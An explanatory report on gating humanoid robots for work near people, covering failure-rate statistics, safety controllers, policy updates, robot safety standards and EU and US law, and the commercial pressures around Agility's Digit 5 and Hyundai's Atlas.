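Medical researchers use this rule to judge whether a drug is safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Both points apply to robots. If the bin robot brushes against someone's sleeve and nobody reports it, the record won't show the contact. Hours spent walking down an empty aisle are also weak evidence of what the robot does in a crowded one.

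The calculation assumes that important conditions, such as the policy, the floor and the work, stay the same, and that failures are independent. Twelve robots with the same policy could all fail on the day a warehouse polishes its floor, so their combined hours are weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of independent hours.

Simulation can supply millions of hours of testing quickly, but the bound then applies to the simulated robot. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) specify the conditions their bound covers: a region of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and a set of disturbances. They then simulate scenarios drawn at random from these conditions. If enough of these pass without a violation, they can say with a chosen confidence that the chance of a violation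 is below a chosen limit. For 95 per cent confidence and a limit of one in a thousand, this takes about 3,000 clean scenarios.

When the policy fails a scenario, the researchers add that scenario to the training set, retrain the policy and test it on new scenarios. When the policy passes, they enlarge the region. For a simulated drone, the final region was 224 times the size of the one they could certify mathematically. The final policies also worked better on real hardware than the initial ones, and the researchers suggest using the region's size as a measure of readiness. The size is useful for comparing policies, but a large region could still give engineers false confidence if the simulator has the wrong friction.

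### Leaving safety to a separate controller

Since firms can't wait 29 years, many rely on a separate safety controller instead of trying to prove that the policy is safe. The Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics plans to use independent safety systems alongside its AI. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), chief executive Daniele Pucci says a machine that is "clever on average" may not be "safe in the worst case". The company expects to begin tests in a working shipyard in early 2027, so it has no results from there yet.

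The argument has simple arithmetic behind it. If the policy does something dangerous r times an hour, and the controller fails to prevent harm in a fraction q of those cases, then

rate of harm = r × q

Suppose r is one per thousand hours and q is one in a thousand. The rate of harm is then one per million hours. To support the figure for the policy, engineers need about 3,000 clean hours, which take ten or eleven days with a fleet that runs 2,000 hours a week. To support the figure for the controller, they need about 3,000 successful interventions, which take a little over eight hours on a test rig that triggers one every ten seconds. The tests have to cover a realistic mix of situations, though, because 3,000 repeats of the same easy case would prove very little.

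Engineers can also calculate how often the controller's components fail. If the policy changes but the controller doesn't, much of the evidence about the controller remains valid.

The weak point is q, which has to include every case the controller doesn't detect as well as those in which it breaks down. If the controller fails to detect one in ten dangerous actions, q is at least 0.1 however reliable its electronics are, and the rate of harm in the example rises from one in a million hours to about one in 10,000.

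| What could go wrong with the bin robot | Can the controller sense it? | Does stopping help? |
|---|---|---|
| It walks towards someone in plain view | Yes | Yes, if the controlled stop works |
| It walks too fast | Yes, if its speed estimate is right | Yes |
| Someone crouches behind the bin it is carrying | Perhaps not | Yes, but only if it sees them |
| A bin starts to slip from its hands | Only with suitable sensors in the hands | No, and a sudden stop may shake the bin loose |
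| Its foot slips and it falls | Yes, but probably too late | No |
| It closes its hand on a worker's fingers | Only if it can tell fingers from a bin | Only if the hand also opens |

The controller and the policy may also fail together. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can cause the policy to steer the robot towards someone and prevent the controller from detecting the danger. *Physical AI* warns that several measurements can agree and still be wrong when they depend on the same faulty calibration. Multiplying r by q is valid only if the policy's dangerous actions are no more likely when the controller is impaired.

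A controlled stop on a humanoid may also rely on the faulty policy for balance. A separately tested balance controller would solve that problem, but it couldn't help if a leg motor had failed.

The policy's behaviour still matters, because a new version that does something dangerous ten times as often causes ten times as much harm, even if the controller works as before. At a gate, engineers should count each controller intervention as a failure of the policy, not as proof that the system is safe.

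The argument for a separate controller is strong when the controller can sense the danger and has a safe action to take. For dangers such as a slipping bin, the firm needs evidence about the policy itself, or physical measures such as lighter bins, a lower lifting height or more distance from people.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

If a firm changes the policy after months of collecting clean hours, the count, strictly speaking, returns to zero for any danger that depends on the policy. Even retraining on the same data, with no intended change, can produce a robot that behaves noticeably differently, as happened in the parcel experiment.

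Some of the evidence gathered with the old policy still applies. Hours of running are still some evidence of the frame's strength and the gears' lifespan, provided that the new policy doesn't load them differently. Tests of an unchanged safety controller still show how quickly it responds to a signal, but not how far the robot travels before it stops, because that depends on the new gait.

*Physical AI* treats a release as a bundle that includes the policy network, the code that prepares its inputs, the controller settings, the firmware and the calibration. Changing any of these can invalidate earlier tests. Shehata's corrupted export files, for example, contained the right network but the wrong joint settings.

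Frequent updates also limit the evidence available for each version. If a fleet runs 2,000 hours a week and gets a new policy every month, each version runs for about 8,700 hours. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate only falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure every 2,900 hours.

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
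| Repeat every stage | Makes the fewest assumptions about what changed | Slow enough to delay safety fixes |
| Rerun a regression suite | Quickly catches the return of known faults | Can miss new faults |
| Release gradually, with rollback | Tests the real work while exposing few people | Finds rare faults slowly, and only after someone may be at risk |

Repeating every stage is the safest choice after a large change, such as a new gait or a heavier arm. But a firm that had to do this for every correction might leave a known fault in place for months.

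A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the previous version passed, together with scenarios rebuilt from past failures. Engineers can run it overnight in simulation and then repeat a few tests with the robot on a hoist. As with Spot's rebuilt falls, some scenarios have to stay out of training. Engineers should replace these held-out scenarios from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best gradually tailors the policy to the suite.

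For a gradual release, *Physical AI* recommends supervised trials of the new policy on a small part of the fleet, alongside robots that still run the old version, with acceptance criteria set beforehand. It also suggests reporting results separately for each hardware configuration, since a better average can hide a decline on one type of gripper.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a staged process of this kind on a simulated robot arm. A new version first had to pass compatibility checks and trials in an isolated simulation (a sandbox). It then ran in "shadow" mode, receiving the robot's live data without controlling the robot. If it passed, the software activated it, monitored it and could restore the old version.

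The researchers ran six rounds of updates with 15 random seeds. When they installed every update without checks, the arm completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks, but unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the last round. With the staged process, it completed 67.4 per cent with no unsafe activations. If the six rounds with 15 seeds count as 90 independent updates, up to about 3 per cent of updates could still be unsafe.

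Shadow mode exposed 40 per cent of the regressions that the sandbox had missed. It would probably be less useful for a walking robot because it is an open-loop test. The new policy proposes a step, but the robot takes the old policy's step, so engineers never see what would have happened after the proposed step.

When Qin and colleagues' arm began to misbehave after an update, rollback succeeded in only 79.8 per cent of cases. Rolling back the bin robot would be harder than restoring a file, because it may be carrying a bin in mid-stride when the fault appears and has to reach a stable posture before it can change policies. Its firmware may also no longer work with the old policy, and rollback can't undo an injury the robot has already caused.

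Problems also take longer to detect in a gradual release than firms may expect. Suppose robots fall once every 300 hours under the old policy and twice as often under the new one. Engineers need about 2,700 hours with the new policy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The full test fleet, which runs 2,000 hours a week, would collect those hours in less than ten days. If only a twentieth of the fleet had the new policy, it would take 27 weeks. It makes sense to run the new policy on the whole fleet behind a fence first, and look for changes in common failures such as falls, before releasing it to a few robots near people.

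*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a way to assess a new policy before it controls the robot. The method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the robot running the old policy. Both policies choose their actions partly at random, so Dejavu can calculate how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to make each recorded choice. It gives more weight to recordings the new policy would have been more likely to produce, then uses the weighted recordings to estimate how often that policy would break a safety limit. The new policy takes over if the upper bound on this estimate is low enough, and otherwise the old one stays in place.

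Dejavu also accounts for repeated tests. If each update had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing, a firm that kept updating would almost certainly release an unsafe policy eventually. Tangri and Calliess instead set a total risk for the system's lifetime and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow. Dejavu improves on this by passing unused shares to later tests.

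In three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each, the method stayed within its total risk limit of 10 per cent and still improved the policies. An older test of the same kind was also safe but allowed hardly any improvement. The "real" environment in these experiments was a second simulation, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a robot.

This method would be hard to use on the bin robot. Trained walking policies usually give the same output for the same input, and the calculation doesn't work without some randomness. The two policies also have to be very similar. A 20-second trip involves 1,000 decisions at 50 a second. If the new policy were just 1 per cent more likely to make each recorded choice, that trip would count about 21,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and a single recording could dominate the result. The method also assumes that conditions stay fixed, but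 floors and gears wear. Its safety limit applies to an average over many trips, so a policy that passes could still do something very dangerous on rare occasions.

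## What do standards and laws require before people share the space?

Major robot standards and machinery laws require a firm to assess its robot's risks, reduce them and show that its protective measures work. None of them requires the firm to test the robot on a hoist, then behind a fence and then at reduced speed. The firm can choose which tests to run and in what order, and it could skip the hoist if it had other good evidence.

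Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements if its manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised). Where no such standard exists, manufacturers still have to assess the risks based on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### What makers and installers have to show

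ISO 10218 divides the work of making an industrial robot safe between the robot's maker (Part 1) and the integrator (Part 2), the firm that turns the robot into a working installation. ISO describes the robot in Part 1 as "an incomplete machine", since an arm has no gripper, task or fence when it leaves the factory.

Suppose a warehouse wants an arm to lift bins off a conveyor. The maker has to show that the arm's safety functions are reliable and supply data on how quickly it stops. The integrator adds the gripper, the conveyor and the fence, and has to assess the hazards they create together. If the gripper can throw a bin over the fence, the integrator has to address that hazard, even if the arm works perfectly.

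Both firms have to verify and validate their work. Verification checks that something meets its specification, and validation checks that it protects people in actual use. Suppose the specification allows the arm 0.5 seconds to stop after someone opens the door. An arm that stops in 0.5 seconds passes verification, but the design fails validation if a person can reach the arm in 0.4 seconds.

The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed several methods for these checks. The 2025 edition brought updated test methods and new categories of robot, according to ANSI, the American standards body. For the arm, the checks might include:

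| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Look for gaps in the fence that someone could reach through |
| Practical test | Open the door while the arm is moving and check that it stops |
| Measurement | Time the stop, and measure how far the arm travels with a full bin |
| Observation during operation | Watch whether workers reach over the fence to free a jammed bin |
| Review of documents | Trace the wiring from the door switch to the safety controller |

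These checks apply to the protective measures. ISO 10218 doesn't require a whole robot to run for a set number of hours without failure before people may come near it.

The firm that uses the robot has duties too. The US version of the standard has a third part for users, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). The trade association A3 (2026) has published a standard for users of industrial mobile robots, R15.08-3, which emphasises risk assessment and the management of change. Moving shelves in a warehouse, for example, may create a blind corner that the original assessment didn't cover.

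### Why a robot that balances doesn't fit

The bin robot is an industrial robot that moves around and may work near people. Standards exist for each of these characteristics, but none properly covers a machine that has to keep its balance. BSI, the British standards body, described most of these gaps in its notice of a proposed new standard.

| Standard | What it covers | Why the bin robot doesn't fit |
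|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Leaves out the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that need active control to balance |
| ISO's working draft on industrial mobile robots | Other mobile robots in workplaces | Also excludes robots that balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Doesn't address industrial sites |

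The person-detection tests for driverless trucks therefore don't formally apply to the bin robot. Its maker can still use them, but has to decide what to add.

Testing a humanoid could require many more measurements than testing an arm. For example, engineers can cover an arm's speeds, loads and reaches with 27 sets of stopping measurements, but repeating them at ten points in a humanoid's stride would take 270 sets.

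Existing standards have gaps beyond balance. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that they also overlook untrained users and the emotional influence of a robot that looks human. These risks matter more in a shop or a home than in a warehouse with trained staff. IEEE's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) likewise has separate chapters on stability and on how people interact with the robots.

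### Standards still being written

ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that balance, but ISO doesn't appear to have published it as of December 2026. That year, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means committee members were reviewing the text. A wider vote and final approval normally follow.

ISO 25785-1 may not be published for some time. Novanta, a component maker that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would mean publication in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gave a timeline of up to four years. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

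Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It won't cover a robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that someone steers remotely throughout a pilot would fall outside it. Nor will it cover the hazards of working in a freezer, which a frozen-food warehouse would have to assess separately.

The draft also covers only the robot. ISO plans a second part for integrators, who decide where the robot walks, what it carries and how people enter the area. Until that part exists, the firm that installs the bin robot will have to combine rules from other standards.

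Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so the finished standard is unlikely to prescribe a sequence of test stages. Leaving the sequence open seems reasonable because a fixed one could quickly become outdated, but it could also let two firms comply after doing very different amounts of testing.

The US is preparing a technical report, R15.108, on the same kind of robot. Technical reports usually give guidance instead of binding requirements. Agility Robotics, which is helping to write both documents, described R15.108 as unfinished while the company was preparing its fifth-generation Digit. A3 doesn't appear to have published the report as of December 2026.

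China is considering mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on nine planned standards, which include requirements for the ethical design and the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua). The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start work on the standards, so manufacturers have no new requirements to follow yet.

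### What changes in the EU in January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under both laws, manufacturers can themselves assess whether many kinds of machine comply. Some higher-risk products must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do so.

The new regulation adds certain machine-learning systems to the higher-risk list, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" (Baker McKenzie, 2025). These systems and the machines that contain them need third-party assessment, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*.

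For the bin robot, the result depends on how it detects people:

- **A laser scanner with fixed rules** doesn't learn, so this provision doesn't apply to it.
- **A neural network that keeps learning in the warehouse** clearly evolves. If it triggers the safety stop, it needs third-party assessment.
- **A neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold** is harder to classify. Machine learning produced its behaviour, but that behaviour no longer changes.

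Most learned detectors today are probably of the third kind, so the uncertainty matters. The Commission's guide to the regulation might resolve it, but an editorial group was still drafting the guide in April 2026. A cautious manufacturer would consult a notified body early.

A similar question applies to the walking policy, because the robot may rely on it for balance during a controlled stop, which is a safety function. A firm that says its safety functions contain no machine learning should therefore have to explain what balances the robot during an emergency stop.

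The regulation also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour. A machine with such a system must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and must be correctable at any time. The first requirement is easier to meet with an arm than with a humanoid, which may stagger out of its permitted area to avoid falling.

Changing a robot later can create new duties. Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. If a warehouse replaced the bin robot's policy with its own and this made the robot more dangerous, the warehouse could take on a manufacturer's legal duties. An update that the original maker had planned for and assessed would not have the same effect.

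### The 2026 amendment

A detector that recognises people could have fallen under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this overlap. Machinery will follow the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the requirements' practical effect will depend on wording the Commission has yet to adopt.

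For about 18 months, then, manufacturers may need third-party assessment of a learned safety component while the detailed AI requirements do not yet apply. During that time, the regulation's general safety requirements still apply, and manufacturers can also rely on relevant standards recognised under the AI Act, if these are ready.

According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives had asked for a delay to some requirements of the Machinery Regulation because the supporting standards weren't ready. The July amendment kept the January 2027 start date.

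### Using AI to detect people

Traditional safety standards work best when engineers can specify what a component should do and analyse how it might fail. A learned person detector is harder to analyse because nobody wrote a rule defining what a person looks like. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to help engineers with such systems. ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024, and Agility was still contributing to it while preparing its new Digit.

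BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists three ways in which AI and safety functions can be combined:

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A neural network detects a person and triggers the stop |
| Under the protection of a conventional safety function | A safety controller stops the robot when the policy makes it walk too fast |
| To design or check a safety function | A language model writes fault-injection tests for the safety controller |

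An earlier report, TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes these uses and also considers AI that is outside a safety function but makes that function act more often. The bin robot's walking policy is an example, since a worse version would trigger the safety controller more often.

The detector in the first row needs the most evidence. Agility wants TS 22440 to require measured performance, including the detection of AI failures, and continued monitoring after deployment. For the bin robot, engineers might have to:

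1. state the conditions in which the detector should work, such as the range of distances, lighting, clothing and postures;
2. measure how often it misses people, using images that played no part in its training;
3. find out whether it misses some people more than others, such as those who are crouching or using a wheelchair;
4. give the robot a way to recognise when the detector is unreliable, and a safe response;
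5. check for new kinds of failure after deployment, for example when the warehouse changes its uniforms.

The measurement in the second step is the hardest. If someone steps into the robot's path five times an hour, and engineers want less than one miss per million hours, the detector must miss fewer than one person in five million. By the rule for clean records, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 15 million independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter every ten seconds, a test rig would need almost five years.

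Taking more images of each encounter wouldn't solve the problem. A detector that misses a dark jacket against a dark shelf in one image will probably miss it in the next. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, is likely to help more, because its readings usually depend less on the jacket's colour.

### What US workplace law requires

The US has no federal workplace safety rule specific to robots, and no agency has to approve an industrial robot before a firm sells it. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. The "general duty clause" of a 1970 law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

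OSHA can use even voluntary standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. The lack of a finished standard for balancing robots makes that recognition harder to prove, but it doesn't excuse the employer. A firm whose own test logs record a fall every 300 hours can't easily argue that it didn't know the robot could fall on someone.

OSHA's general machine rules also apply. Employers must guard dangerous moving parts. Before workers service a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy, they usually have to isolate its power and make the stored energy safe. A humanoid stores energy just by standing, so technicians should lower the bin robot to the floor or hang it from a hoist before they disconnect the battery.

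Employers have to report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission for treatment within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses, so OSHA might never learn of it if a humanoid thrashed on a hoist in an American laboratory and the engineers dodged its arms, as in the H1 videos.

### Who protects people during the tests?

Product laws mostly apply when a firm sells a machine or puts it into service. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories. Workplace law is therefore engineers' main protection during early trials. It requires their employer to assess the risks and provide safe equipment. The research exemption is much harder to claim for a pilot in a customer's warehouse.

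The 2026 amendment creates another route for testing high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on the market. EU countries may allow tests in real-world conditions if the developer and the relevant authority agree on a test plan. Countries that do so must first set up a framework that provides a high level of protection for health and safety, and notify the Commission.

The framework must also include safeguards from the AI Act. In general, participants have to give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. Qualified people must oversee the test, and developers have to report serious incidents. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to another six.

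Consent is a weaker safeguard at work than in most research. A warehouse worker may worry that refusing to work near the bin robot will annoy a manager, even if the law forbids any penalty. The employer could make refusal easier by offering the same shift and pay in an area without robots.

In the US, a pilot may involve two employers, because the robot firm employs the technicians and the warehouse employs the people who walk past. OSHA can hold more than one employer responsible for the same hazard, so neither can leave safety to the other. Before the pilot, they should agree on who can stop the robot, who investigates a fall and who decides when work may resume.

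OSHA's rules cover employees, so they may not protect an unpaid student in a university laboratory or a founder testing a robot alone. University studies with volunteers often need approval from an ethics board, but a private firm usually doesn't need that approval to test a robot around its own staff.

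## How have robot firms decided when people may come near?

Robot firms largely decide for themselves when people may come near their robots. In the US, no agency has to approve a humanoid before people work beside it, and the international standard for robots that balance is still a draft. The decision can therefore depend on customers, investors and launch dates as well as test results.

Agility Robotics says it has improved the safety system of its Digit robot several times, and that each time it has kept the robots it deployed behind barriers.

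### How Agility added protection but kept the barriers

Agility Robotics grew out of a small university research team that tested robots well away from the public. The company says safety was then "far from a priority" because the team built the robots for its own use. That changed once it had customers, and its first deployments, including one at Amazon in 2023, taught it how strict industrial safety requirements can be.

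At first, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. A remote stop can protect a worker only if someone notices the danger and presses the button.

Agility next added the external safety controller that made Digit fall when communication failed. These falls were a new hazard, and the barrier protected warehouse workers from them but did not protect a technician who had gone inside it.

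The company then moved the controller on board and added a controlled stop. heise online also describes FSoE, a safety protocol for messages sent over an EtherCAT network. Such protocols add checks to each message so the receiver can detect when one is late, missing or corrupted. Agility also supplied a control pendant so customers' staff could intervene.

These changes made Digit better at stopping, but it still couldn't detect people nearby. At a factory owned by the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Digit carried 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. It couldn't sense people there, so Agility relied on a plexiglass barrier to keep the robot from walking into anyone.

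### What Digit 5 changes

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a robot meant to work without barriers (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*). Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It also gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move.

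*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a robot that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible response for a machine that can't stand without power. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass, so the robot has less far to fall, and it may be able to hold the posture with its motors off. But kneeling takes time, so engineers need to measure the longest it can take, as with any other stop.

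Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands about 1.81 metres tall, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The earlier Digit weighed about 65 kilograms. If Digit 5's centre of mass falls by 1 metre, the fall releases about 1,260 joules, twice as much as when the bin robot falls. Agility plans to remove the barriers around Digit 5, even though it could do more harm in a fall than the robots the company kept behind them.

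Person detection also gives less protection against falls than against any other hazard. A robot that kneels whenever someone comes close should rarely fall on them, but only if it detects them in time and its legs are working. The case for removing the barrier depends on both conditions, and a fault in one leg could stop the robot from kneeling properly just as someone walks past.

Agility appears to have learned from its experience with the external controller. Jonathan Hurst, its co-founder and chief robot officer, told MoveTheNeedle.news that safety decisions stay on the robot and that the independent safety system can intervene without a cloud connection. Person detection will also run on board, using the NVIDIA computer from the loading-dock test described earlier.

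Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a manager stop a robot instantly, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A ceiling camera, for example, could warn Digit about someone behind a shelf. But if the connection to these systems fails, Digit has to keep its balance and slow down, or it could again endanger people nearby. The pendant has a more basic limit, since one manager can't watch a hundred robots.

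### What the 65,000 hours cover

Agility often cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. The figure appeared in June 2026, when GeekWire reported on the company's planned stock-market listing, and again in September and November. Because it stayed the same for five months while robots were working, it is evidently a rounded marketing figure and shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate without the underlying log.

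Digit logged the hours doing real work. At the logistics firm GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins from mobile robots to conveyors. Work like this can show how often bins jam, which parts wear out and how many times a shift a technician has to go inside the barrier.

However, hours worked behind a barrier can't show how often Digit 5 would fail to detect a person. Most of these hours also came from a different machine. Digit 5 has redesigned legs, new actuators and twice the weight, all of which affect how it walks, stops and falls. The hours are better evidence for the way Agility installs and manages robots than for the new robot's safety near people.

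Agility's headline numbers cover hours, sites and bins, but not falls or how often the safety controller had to intervene. A customer comparing Digit with another humanoid would need those last two figures more than the total hours.

### The dates for barrier-free work

In March 2025, Agility Robotics presented upgrades to its existing Digit robot as part of its commitment to cooperative safety. A year later, the company said it "remains on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026".

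| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Upgrades to the existing Digit, presented as part of a commitment to cooperative safety |
| March 2026 | Agility on track to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026 |
| September 2026 | Launch of the Digit 5 design |
| October 2026 | Two more GXO sites to start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later |
| November 2026 | Early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, general availability by the end of that year |

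Agility unveiled the robot in 2026, but customers won't receive it until 2027, and most may have to wait until the end of that year. Whether the company kept to its March 2026 schedule therefore depends on what it meant by "deliver". In November, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as "a development objective".

A delay may mean that a gate worked as intended and held back a robot that wasn't ready. But none of these announcements explains why the dates changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was safety tests, manufacturing or something else.

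GXO plans to open its new sites with Digit 4, so it can train staff and set up the work behind barriers, then switch to Digit 5 later. If Digit 5 is late or does badly in tests, the sites can keep using Digit 4. A firm that designed a whole warehouse around barrier-free robots would find it much harder to wait.

### Why Agility wants the barriers gone

Agility has a commercial reason to remove the walls around its robots. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each one is "surrounded by a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If Diez meant feet, each enclosure would cover about 19 square metres, and 150 of them would cover about 2,800, not counting aisles. Walls also limit a robot to work that can be brought to it, such as bins on a conveyor.

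In The Robot Report, Hurst calls cooperative safety "the critical unlock for scaled humanoid adoption". Agility Robotics expects each step, from factories to shops and hospitals and eventually to homes, to open a much larger market than the last. It argues that the firms that build the best safety foundation will succeed, rather than those moving fastest today.

This argument gives Agility a reason to take safety seriously, and at least one customer's behaviour is consistent with it. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has run several pilots with its robot, Digit. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was still an active customer, Agility's spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with Amazon again once Agility launched its next, cooperatively safe robot.

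The argument is weaker if customers can't tell a safe robot from an unsafe one. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. If buyers have little else to go on, a firm that spends an extra year on testing may lose orders to one with a better demonstration video.

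Agility's plan is also partly circular. The company says that working in new environments provides the experience it needs to improve its safety technology. If 100 Digit 5 robots each worked 330 hours a month and met someone 20 times an hour, they would have 660,000 encounters a month, far more than a test hall could stage with mannequins. But those encounters would involve real workers, so Agility needs strong evidence of safety before the first one. It can then use the early months to refine that evidence.

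### What the money does to the gate

Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 5 November 2026 by merging with a company set up to take another business public. The merger and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses. The merger also required Agility to publish financial details that its private American rivals don't have to disclose.

Agility Robotics' merger filing showed sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion, roughly 1,400 times its annual sales, and almost all of that value depends on robots the company hasn't yet delivered.

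The filing includes a plan for about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The 2027 figure is hard to reconcile with the launch dates. If general availability comes only at the end of 2027, most of those 800 robots would have to go to early-access customers, who should be getting a small number of closely watched robots.

Delay would be expensive for Agility. *Agility Robotics*, an analysis by Sankar (2026) for the venture capital firm Dynamo, puts the cost of materials for each robot at about $150,000 at launch. Materials for 800 robots would therefore cost about $120 million. Agility plans to keep ownership of many of them and charge customers $8,500 a month for each. If a safety problem kept the finished robots in storage, the company would have spent the money but would collect no rent.

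The main order creates a similar pressure. Agility reports more than $300 million in orders, and both GeekWire and Sankar trace the figure to one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots. At the standard rate, delaying the full fleet by a month would postpone about $8.5 million in revenue, nearly five times Agility's sales for all of 2025.

The contract may also protect people, because the orders depend on "certain contractual milestones, product features and/or specifications". If barrier-free operation is one of those features, the customer can refuse robots that lack it. A large buyer with its own safety engineers could assess the robot more strictly than anyone else does before it works near people.

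That buyer has a financial interest in accepting the robots, though. According to Sankar, the contract gives it warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, and more of these take effect as more robots enter service. Nearly two-thirds of Agility's 2025 sales also went to related parties, mainly an unnamed investor. A customer who owns part of the supplier, or expects to, has more reason than an ordinary buyer to overlook a bad test.

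Pressure to relax safety settings may continue after delivery. Sankar estimates that Digit costs about the same as human labour when it works roughly 330 hours a month, or two shifts. At $8,500 a month, that is about $26 an hour. If people walking past make Digit stop or kneel for ten minutes in every hour, the cost rises to about $31 per productive hour. Smaller detection zones or a shorter wait before the robot gets up would save the warehouse money, so it may ask for them. Agility needs to decide in advance which of these settings a customer may change.

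### What Agility has told investors about risk

Agility Robotics' *Agility Opens New Fremont Facility to Accelerate Physical AI Development* (July 2026) ends with a list of the company's main risks for investors. The list covers unproven technology, past losses, competition, cybersecurity, legal proceedings and changes in AI regulation, among many others, but doesn't mention the possibility that a robot could injure someone.

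This omission is weak evidence about the company's attitude, because the list is a standard legal summary that refers investors to the longer "Risk Factors" section of the merger filing. Still, an injury could stop deployments at every site at once, so it belongs in a short list of risks for a firm with one product.

The filings disclose more about Agility's cash. Before the merger, management stated that the company's cash would not last a year. Agility held $103 million at the end of 2025 and had used almost $100 million that year. So while its engineers were preparing the Digit 5 launch, the company needed the merger to go through, and an impressive launch would have helped to persuade shareholders. If the head of safety had needed to recommend a delay, it would have come at a very awkward time, though this doesn't mean that anyone weakened a test.

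Damion Shelton, Agility's chairman, told the US Senate in March 2026 that safety often lags behind technical ability and that "we owe the general public a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). Agility's listing will give the public regular data on its sales and losses, but publishing data on falls and missed detections would be voluntary.

### Atlas has dates but no published pass marks

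Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to put about 25,000 Atlas humanoids into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. To prepare them first, it has built the Robotics Metaplant Application Center at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. The center began pilot operations in June 2026 and opened fully on 22 September, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*.

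The centre imitates a production site. Atlas practises preparing materials and sorting parts into the order in which workers will fit them to cars, a job called sequencing. Trainers currently teach the robots by controlling them remotely, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026).

| Date | Step for Atlas |
|---|---|
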